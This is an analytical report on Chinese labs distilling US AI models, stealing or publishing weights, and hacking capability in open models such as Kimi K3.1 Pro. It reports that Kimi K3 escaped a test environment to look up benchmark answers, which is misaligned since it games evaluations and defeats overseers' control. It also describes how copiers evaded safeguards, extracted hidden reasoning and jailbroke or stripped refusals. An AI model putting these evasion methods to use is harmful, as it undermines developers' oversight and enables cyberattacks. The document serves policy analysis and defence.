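The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, nor did Alibaba in June, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

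Outsiders can't verify most of the evidence. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by matching internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case fitted the public profiles of senior staff. It described this evidence but did not publish the records. The agencies' advisory supports these claims, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. Large-scale copying almost certainly took place, because several US companies have reported the same behaviour on different systems. It is less certain which companies were responsible, and even less certain how much their models benefited.

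### How much copying helps

The agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build models, "not merely a supplement". They also said that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of the copied data.

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much copying could contribute to a model's training. If an average exchange yields 2,000 useful tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain about 300 billion tokens. Developers usually train a base model on well over ten trillion tokens of general text, so copied answers can't replace that stage. They could easily supply most of the later training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would yield only 300 million tokens, too few to explain a frontier model. However, DeepSeek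 also used Claude as a grader, which can be useful at much lower volume.

Chip controls can make it hard to build a base model worth improving, but they do little to stop a developer that already has one from training it on copied answers. Anthropic argues that the controls limit copying too, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly right. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so training a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters at a time, on 300 billion tokens would require about 2 × 10²³ calculations. A Chinese company can rent 760 H200 chips at one site without triggering the November licence rule. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second each, those chips would finish in about a week. Training the base model on 15 trillion tokens would take them 50 times as long.

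Copying can also start very soon after a US release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Most of the lag for a copied skill must therefore come from collecting answers, training and testing rather than waiting for access.

### Do filters leave a gap in exploit skills?

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks in July but badly at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Anthropic's filters may have kept attacks out of the answers Moonshot trained on. If so, US companies can slow the spread of the most dangerous abilities while still selling their best models.

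Z.ai's preparations for GLM-5.3 are the best evidence that filters can hinder copiers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers turned public records of vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. They first tried to have Claude Fable solve them but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then had another US company's best model solve the exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions, because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's filters worked, but Z.ai still got its data, because copiers can switch to a less guarded model that can do the job.

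Anthropic's research, however, suggests that filters can't keep hacking skill out of a copy entirely. It found that distilling a frontier model can help the student model acquire dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about hacking, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic published no figures for this, but the finding is consistent with how Mythos Preview acquired its abilities.

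A simpler explanation for Kimi K3's weakness is that Opus 4.6 was itself bad at exploits, as Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed. Moonshot sent most of the requests it relayed to Opus models, and a model trained on Opus 4.6's answers would write poor exploits even if Opus 4.6 had answered every request. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 performed about equally on the range "The Last Ones". If Kimi K3 also matched an unfiltered Opus 4.6 on ExploitBench, there would be no gap to attribute to the filters, but if it did much worse, the filters would be a likely cause.

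In July, Kratsios made a more specific accusation, reported by Stan, that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. This would have been difficult in the time available. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and disabled it worldwide after a government order on 12 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Even with access throughout, Moonshot would have had only five weeks to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of its September report, mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case is Z.ai's. Moonshot may have distilled Fable without being noticed, but Anthropic's public evidence points to Opus as the model it distilled.

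Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 by September, so Moonshot probably did not learn these attacks from it. Moonshot may have copied general skills from Fable 5, which is the same model with filters, learned from another company's model, or trained on its own practice networks. Whichever it did, filters on hacking requests did not hold back its model's ability to attack networks for long.

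The narrower claim about exploits is still untested, because AISI did not evaluate Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploit writing. If the model scored near Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench, Moonshot would have made a large jump in network attacks but not in exploit writing, as the hypothesis predicts. If it scored near the 76% that the top US models had reached by July, any gap the filters caused would have lasted three months at most.

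### Stealing the weights

Distillation takes time and produces an imperfect copy. Someone who stole the weights would have the original, and the lag would shrink to the time needed to move the files and set up servers. The size of the leading US models is secret, but Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that much in just over six hours. The thief would not need a training cluster, since three eight-chip servers can run a model of that size.

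A thief could steal the weights before the developer releases the model, so the lag could even become negative. The developer's filters and account bans would not apply to the stolen copy, and the thief could train away its refusals. The thief could also distil the stolen model, with full access to its output probabilities and internal activations, and present the resulting model as its own work. Evaluators who tested that model after its release would see that it was surprisingly good, but not where it came from.

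A stolen model becomes outdated, however. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a thief would have to break in repeatedly to keep up. A government that stole a model would also have good reason to keep it secret. Theft would therefore speed up a state's access to a capability much more than criminals' ability to download it.

Developers protect their model weights partly by limiting how fast data can leave their networks. If a company limits unexplained outbound traffic to ten megabits per second, copying 2.8 terabytes takes 26 days instead of six hours, which gives the security team far longer to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. These measures were aimed mainly at skilled criminals and other non-state attackers. Stopping a determined state is much harder. In 2024 the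 research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, and only the highest is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

Insiders can get past many of these defences because they already have authorised access. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology to benefit Chinese companies. He took technical documents rather than a model. Such documents help a rival build its own systems, but they save much less time than a model's weights would.

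Unauthorised users can also reach a restricted model without stealing it, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations, any of whose employees or suppliers might share or lose a login. If each organisation had a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. This does less damage than theft of the weights, because the intruder loses access once Anthropic closes the account. Given enough time, though, an intruder could still use the model to find flaws or collect answers for distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had not observed any attempt to distil Mythos Preview.

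### What US companies do about it

To detect copying, companies look for patterns across many requests. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are not. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to find these patterns, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can ban them together. It also makes some users verify their identity, for example when an account seems to operate from China. It shares technical evidence with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

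Other measures make the answers less useful to copiers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and its interface returns the full version only as an encrypted reference. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by giving the reference to Claude in a new session and having it turn the reference back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from altering the conversation before the hidden reasoning, a method copiers often used to make the model reveal it.

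The evidence that these defences work is mixed. Z.ai's retreat from Fable is the clearest success. In another case, a developer tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. The number of exchanges Anthropic disclosed rose from over 16 million in February to about 190 million in September. Better detection accounts for some of that rise, but the increase still suggests that the defences are not deterring copying.

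Martindale (2026) noted in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that copying from purchased transcripts is even harder to stop. Real users wrote the requests for their own purposes, so the traffic contains no sign of copying. A company can take action against the reseller, but it can't take back the saved conversations.

The September advisory recommended a more aggressive defence, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objected that innocent customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This is especially serious in security work, where a hospital technician mistaken for a copier might leave a real flaw unrepaired. Openly refusing to answer protects less against copying but does not mislead users.

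### What the US government has done

The US government has so far responded mostly by publicizing the copying. In an April memo to federal agencies, Kratsios accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the volume of copying that Anthropic recorded from May to July supports his view.

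US law gives developers weak protection against unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that export controls did not cover it. Using stolen cards and access keys is illegal whatever the purpose, but it is less clear whether training a model on a competitor's answers is illegal. In its essay *2028*, Anthropic asked Congress to state that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for US developers to share evidence. By mid-May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject, an early step towards a law.

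Sanctions would go further, but they would strain relations with China. Freifeld reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a security risk. That month the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, a decision Alibaba is contesting. By September China was threatening countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models. A blacklist would work, if at all, by threatening the chip purchases and foreign business that a company like Alibaba conducts under its own name. It would not by itself close the proxy accounts, since the companies behind them already hide who they are.

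## Publishing the weights

Once a developer has used chips and copied answers to build a capable model, it can make that model available to everyone else by publishing the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, on 5 November. From that day, hospitals, criminal groups and foreign intelligence services could all run the model on their own machines.

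### What a developer publishes

The weights are a set of very large files. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July along with software for running the model efficiently and reliably, according to Feng (2026), *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. The download page for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the few lines of code that start the model in vLLM, a standard program for serving a model to many users.

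Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro gave no information about the training data or computing power, as Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Outsiders can run, study and retrain the model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch. This hardly limits attackers, who need only a working copy.

Both models come with Moonshot's own licences. Feng writes that K3's licence lets developers use, copy, modify and distribute the software, although the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the licence restrictive. A licence may change what a bank or a cloud company does with the model, but it won't deter anyone who already plans to commit a crime with it.

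Moonshot released K3.1 Pro to customers of its own service 12 days before it published the weights. During those days it could still have corrected a fault or withdrawn the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that an earlier model, K3, escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. K3's weights were already public by then, so it was too late for Moonshot to correct or withdraw it.

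### Hardware and hosting services

Few people can run a model of this size at home. The memory it needs depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each of the 2.8 trillion parameters. The files take about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Using fewer bits usually reduces quality somewhat. Hugging Face labels the published version 8-bit. The table assumes Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each and leaves some room for the model's working memory.

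| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Chips needed for the weights alone | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 40 | 6 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 10 | 2 |

Even the 4-bit version would fill 44 consumer graphics cards of 32 gigabytes each, so renting servers is more realistic. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per H200, three servers would cost about $1,700 a day. The same money would buy about 40 successful attacks on AISI's easier ranges through a hosted service, based on AISI's estimate of $42 each. Private servers therefore make financial sense only for a heavy user, though a careful criminal might pay extra to keep a hosted service from seeing the attacks.

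People without the hardware to run the model can use a hosting service. A cloud company downloads the weights and sells access by the token to anyone with an account. According to Park (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a third less than it charged for K3. Hosts don't depend on US chips. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud unit had K3 working with its own Zhenwu chips, and that a computing platform built on Huawei's Ascend chips had also adapted to K3.

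A host can filter requests, keep logs and ban accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. For a model this large, hosts are the main parties still able to notice someone preparing an attack. But customers can choose their host, and one that doesn't check on its customers will attract people who want to avoid detection.

### Which safeguards survive

Refusal training is the only one of the developer's safeguards that is included in published weights, and the Chinese models that testers examined in 2026 had very little of it.

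DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused requests from UK AISI but complied when asked again. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and that AISI did not have to trick or modify it. According to Faisal, AISI used the model through an online interface, so any filters that service may have had did not block the requests either.

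SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, got the same result from Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model did not refuse any of the hacking tasks or any of the biology tasks with possible uses in weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

Closed models can also be jailbroken. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can patch a closed model once it learns of a jailbreak, and publishing the weights permanently gives up that advantage. AISI has called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder.

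Stronger refusals would still be worth having in open models. They would stop some people who use a hosted service and lack the skill or patience to get around them, and a model that does the whole job helps these people most. A competent group could remove the refusals or pick another model.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove the skill

If users can strip out refusals, a more durable safeguard is to release a model that never learned to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Moonshot tried to produce one. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro got steadily better at these skills as Moonshot scaled up its later training, and that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between the basic training on general text and the final training on tasks. Moonshot removed the security material and tasks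 but kept the general coding tasks.

Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, which somebody must have chosen to include, even if the purpose was defensive.

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. It contains recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The software's protections are switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to gain the ability to run any command on the target. Moonshot counts a task as solved if any of three attempts works.

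| Model | Score | The same score as tasks out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the benchmark probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the result doesn't establish that the removal had any effect. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

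At face value, the effect is still small. Removing the data undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the released version succeeds on 43% of single attempts and the uncut version on 54%. A fourth attempt would bring the released version to 89%, almost level with the uncut version after three, so an attacker could make up for the missing data with about one extra attempt per target.

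One reason may be that Moonshot began too late. Park explains that K3.1 Pro starts from the same base model as K3. Moonshot did not repeat the basic training, so the model kept whatever it had already learned about security from general text. Removing security material from the beginning might achieve more, but would require training a new base model at great expense.

Another reason is that much of hacking is ordinary computer work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark tests how well a model uses a computer's command line, which intruders also use to explore networks. Moonshot can delete lessons on stealing passwords, but deleting the ability to read configuration files, write scripts and recover from errors would ruin the product it sells.

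However, general coding skill does not easily explain the whole improvement. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored only about five points higher than K3 (61.2% against 55.95%), while its exploit score more than doubled. Some security material may have passed through the filter. Skill at writing exploits may also improve in jumps, as skill at long network attacks can.

K3 took over the target on a third of these tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's benchmark must be easier, and K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on it is weak evidence of how the model would do against the Chrome browser. Even so, the jump from a third to 81% between July and October makes it less likely that US companies' filters left a lasting gap in exploit skills, at least on software like this.

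AISI then found the released model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges. This shows that a model can go through this kind of filtering and still take over a simulated company network. The removal may have weakened the model's performance on the ranges, but AISI did not test the version from before the removal. Moonshot has both versions and could check by running each on the same range.

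Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company does not claim to have made the model harmless. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with a model from June is consistent with that.

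This rule is weak because it considers only a model's abilities, not the safeguards on it. The public could use Mythos 5's abilities only behind Fable 5's filters, so an open model of equal strength would give people unfiltered access they did not have before, even if it came months later. The rule also lets the abilities of open models rise as fast as those of the most capable closed models. In effect, it gives defenders about three months to prepare, which is less than the lag AISI has measured.

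One company's restraint also can't do much if its rivals don't show the same restraint. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored slightly higher on the benchmark than the released K3.1 Pro.

### Putting the skill back

Moonshot's scores compare two versions it trained itself, so they don't show how much further training an outsider would need to restore what the company removed, or to go beyond it.

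Training data is easy to find in the same kind of public vulnerability records that Z.ai used. The training also takes little computing power. Training K3.1 Pro on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, which three rented servers could do in roughly 18 hours at a realistic speed. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because ordinary training needs several times as much as running the model. Someone short of memory can freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, but it is uncertain how well that works for a skill as complex as exploit writing. Reinforcement learning would take even more computing power, because the model has to make many long attempts for each training update.

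The answer matters less for K3.1 Pro because, on Moonshot's figures, there are only ten points to recover. It would matter a great deal for a future model if its developer had removed most of the skill. A useful test would be to give a capable team a fixed budget to retrain such a model and publish the scores before and after. Without that test, a low score at release describes only the unmodified model, which malicious users may retrain.

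### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed the public release of the weights for a security assessment. Each month of delay gives defenders another month to prepare before attackers can download the model. If the lag is otherwise six months, a one-month delay lengthens it by a sixth.

An assessment is more useful if the developer acts on it by removing skills from the model, telling software makers about the flaws it found, or deciding not to publish it. The Next Web reported that Z.ai had issued no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so the company had not committed in advance to stop at any particular level of danger. GLM-5.3 became an open-weight model. The best evidence of the published model's abilities comes from Epoch AI, which placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

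### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware and restrict exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. The draft cites the risk that such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

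According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that papers or open-source releases have already made public, and offers a simpler licensing procedure for open-source exports. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

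The controls would therefore not cover models already on Hugging Face, which are beyond their reach in practice anyway. It is unclear whether a new general coding model that finds vulnerabilities well would count as a vulnerability-discovery tool. If officials decide that it does, its developer would need a licence before publishing, and Beijing could formally refuse. If they reserve the term for specialised products, the controls would miss the models that matter most.

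Because online access is exempt, a Chinese company could sell foreigners access to a model whose weights it was not allowed to publish. This makes some sense as a security measure, because the company can monitor how the service is used, but it does little good if the service never refuses a request.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not delay the release of a model that strong.

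### Does Beijing want the strongest models published?

So far, publishing weights has suited China. Xi Jinping has backed open weights, while stressing "human control" over AI. Free models attract users abroad who might not use a Chinese company's own service, and they give developers a reason to support Chinese chips, as happened with K3. They also ease the chip shortage, because foreign hosts run the models for foreign customers on their own hardware.

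These benefits are greatest for a country that is behind. When it publishes a model, it gives away little that its main rival lacks, and it makes the rival's product harder to sell at a high price. Publishing becomes less attractive as Chinese models approach the frontier. A government that values a new hacking ability for its own operations would rather keep it exclusive for a while, especially if it already requires companies to report the flaws they discover. Publishing would also give the model to criminals everywhere, whose targets would include Chinese hospitals and factories.

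China's existing rules give only limited guidance because they focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web. The draft export controls suggest that officials have begun to take hacking more seriously. Beijing's interests probably still favour publishing models that are a few months behind the best US ones, but are much less likely to favour publishing a model that leads the world in hacking.

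Moonshot's rule against extending the frontier would produce the same pattern, so the two motives will be hard to tell apart. A growing delay between a model's launch and the publication of its weights would be an early sign of a change. The delay was 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. A flagship model whose weights stay unpublished would be a clearer sign.

### What defenders gain

In the best-known defensive use of an open model, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI breach after US models' safeguards had hindered the work. Such refusals are hard to avoid because an investigator who pastes in the attacker's code and asks what it does and how to reproduce it looks very much like an attacker. An open model also lets the victim keep its logs, and any passwords in them, on its own machines.

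Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has AI engineers and access to servers, and it knew which model to use. Its experience is good evidence that expert responders need a model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence about a regional hospital, which would probably depend on a security company to run the model. US developers could meet some of this need by giving responders versions of their models with fewer safeguards, if they approve a victim within hours of a breach.

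Moonshot makes a different argument, that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This is plausible because much of that software is too obscure or too confidential for an outside programme to cover. Other companies are building on the same idea. Cisco has released Antares, open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, and the French company Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small model that a host can use to screen a larger model's inputs and outputs.

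The drawback to all these benefits is that publication gives defenders no head start. Attackers get the model on the same day, and defenders still have to write, test and install fixes. Open models help most where defenders would otherwise have nothing.

### Would a ban help?

Feng reports that Kimi K3's release in July set off an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models, as their growing use abroad worried Washington. Supporters of restrictions can point to the refusal tests, and to the money and influence that wide adoption brings Chinese developers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic used to complain mainly about the theft of its intellectual property but now presents safety as its chief concern about open weights. Anthropic also competes with the companies a ban would hurt. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that run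 these models, wants the US to embrace Chinese AI.

US policy has so far focused on closed models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open models.

A ban could change what law-abiding Americans do. Large US cloud companies would stop offering Kimi, and US businesses would stop building products on it. Fewer American systems would then be exposed if a future Chinese model contained a hidden weakness. Casual misuse would also become less convenient, since people without their own servers would have to find a foreign host.

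A ban could not take back files that have already been downloaded, so one adopted now would come too late for K3.1 Pro. Even a ban in force before a release would have to stop every download, because one copy abroad is enough to supply everyone else. Foreign hosts could run the model on Chinese chips. Ransomware gangs already break US hacking laws and would be unlikely to obey a ban.

A ban's effect on future releases is harder to predict. A Chinese developer that lost American users would have less reason to publish and might keep its best model closed. It might just as well publish anyway to reach users in the rest of the world. A ban would add the most preparation time if it persuaded developers to wait, but there is no good evidence yet that it would.

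Rules for hosting services look more promising than a ban on the models. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs several servers, so most people will use one through a company that can check their identity and watch for attacks. The US could require hosts on its territory to do both and still let a hospital's security firm run Kimi on its own machines. Determined attackers would move to hosts elsewhere, and the rule would become less effective as smaller models reached the same level. But for the models of late 2026, it would restore some of the missing safeguards for the many users who can't afford their own servers.

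## How Chinese companies and the state use the capability

Publishing a model's weights matters less to the Chinese state than to people who have no other way to use a strong model. Companies in China must tell the government about the software flaws they find, whichever model they used, and Chinese state hackers have been using US models since at least 2025.

### The 2021 reporting rules

In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. Any company doing business in China must report a vulnerability in its own products, or in products it uses, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish code that demonstrates an attack, and they may describe a flaw before a fix exists only if they coordinate with the ministry and the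 product's owner. Mandatory reporting means the Chinese government learns about flaws while attackers can still use them, whereas the US system relies on voluntary reports to the software's maker.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced where the reports go. The industry ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team. CNCERT/CC's partners can also read them, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the US insurer Anthem.

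The MSS also runs its own vulnerability database, CNNVD, and requires partner companies to supply it with vulnerabilities. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 such companies, with at least 1,190 researchers who supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including at least 141 critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso think the MSS almost certainly evaluates these vulnerabilities for use in attacks.

It is hard to prove that a particular report led to an attack, because the attackers may have found the flaw themselves, but the indirect evidence is fairly strong. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the MSS was holding back critical flaws from its database for use in operations. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and named the new rules as a likely cause, although it had less than a year of data. The authorities also enforce the duty to report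 flaws. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to report a severe flaw in Log4j, a very common logging program.

### Contests and contractors

Hacking contests are another source of flaws. Competitors break into popular products for prize money, and at foreign contests the makers then learn how to fix the flaws. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese experts from travelling to contests abroad. Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, later showed its employees discussing a request to the police ministry for zero-days discovered at the Tianfu Cup, a domestic contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the leaked logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

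The MSS often hires contractors to carry out its operations, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, which advises the US Congress. One company can therefore find a flaw and another can use it in an attack, so neither has to build a whole espionage operation.

The Chinese state was interested in automated hacking before today's language models existed. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* describes Chinese contests for software that finds, exploits and repairs flaws by itself. A military university won the first contest in 2017, and within two years the armed forces were running their own.

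### What AI changes at each step

By Cary and Del Rosso's minimum figures, each researcher in the MSS network supplies fewer than two vulnerabilities a year. Bernsen argued on a Lawfare podcast that China's larger workforce should worry policymakers because vulnerability research is highly manual. AI could make that advantage less important. If models do most of the searching, output depends less on the number of researchers and more on computing power, which China is short of.

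But the best Chinese researchers are also scarce. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, argued in *From World Champions to State Assets*, published in War on the Rocks, that China relies on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical weaknesses in US systems. A model that can do part of their work would relieve that shortage in a way that hiring more ordinary staff can't.

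AI would also bring more companies into the reporting system. The 48-hour rule covers even software that a company only uses. A Chinese bank that used an open model to scan its foreign software would have to report any vulnerabilities it found, so the state would receive them even if the bank scanned only to protect itself.

The number of flaws that the government knows about and nobody has fixed is roughly

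N = r × T,

where r is the number reported per day and T is the average number of days until a fix. If the 1,955 flaws a year in the MSS database took 90 days each to fix, about 480 would be open at any time. If AI tripled the number of reports and the extra work doubled repair times, the figure would be about 2,900. The 90 days are an assumption, but makers of software were already struggling to keep up with Mythos Preview's discoveries in April.

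The government would then have to sort through far more reports. Many AI-generated reports are false alarms, and a real flaw is useless to an intelligence agency if nobody can exploit it or no target runs the software. Models that write reliable exploits would help most, since they could both test a report and turn the flaw into a tool.

Defenders' use of AI works against this. A flaw that an agency has kept secret for years loses its value once someone else finds it with AI and the maker fixes it. Stockpiles of old flaws should therefore lose value faster, and it should become more important to have a steady supply of new ones, which China's rules are well suited to provide.

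### 360's claim to match Mythos

The security company 360, also known as Qihoo 360, became famous for antivirus software and now also serves the state. Antipov (2026), in *Qihoo 360*, reports Cary's finding that the company had supplied at least 35 vulnerabilities a year to the MSS database. The Chinese state outlet Huanqiu reported in *国家信息安全漏洞库发布新一期名单 360获评核心级技术支撑单位* that 360 is one of 11 companies in the database's top tier of suppliers. The US imposed trade sanctions on 360 in 2020.

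In April 2026 Benincasa published an analysis of 360's AI claims on Natto Thoughts, a site about Chinese cybersecurity. By then 360 was saying its "Vulnerability Discovery Agent" had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, some in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Benincasa described 360 as positioning itself as a competitor to Anthropic. *AI vulnerability scanning*, a news article on his analysis, added that doubts remained about how close 360 had come to being one.

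On 24 June 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, announced a tool called Tulongfeng, "China's version of Mythos", at a conference in Beijing. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports his claim that it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic capability. He said 360 made up for this with agent software that combines models with the company's security expertise, vulnerability databases and automated tools.

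Some of the agents decide which parts of a program are most at risk, and others trace data from file to file to find mistakes. The system then writes an exploit and runs it in an isolated environment, so that 360 reports only flaws it has confirmed. This is a sensible design, and AISLE's record with live software suggests that good agent software can find serious flaws without the best model. Antipov also cites a test by Semgrep in which the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 was better at finding flaws than the latest Claude models at the time.

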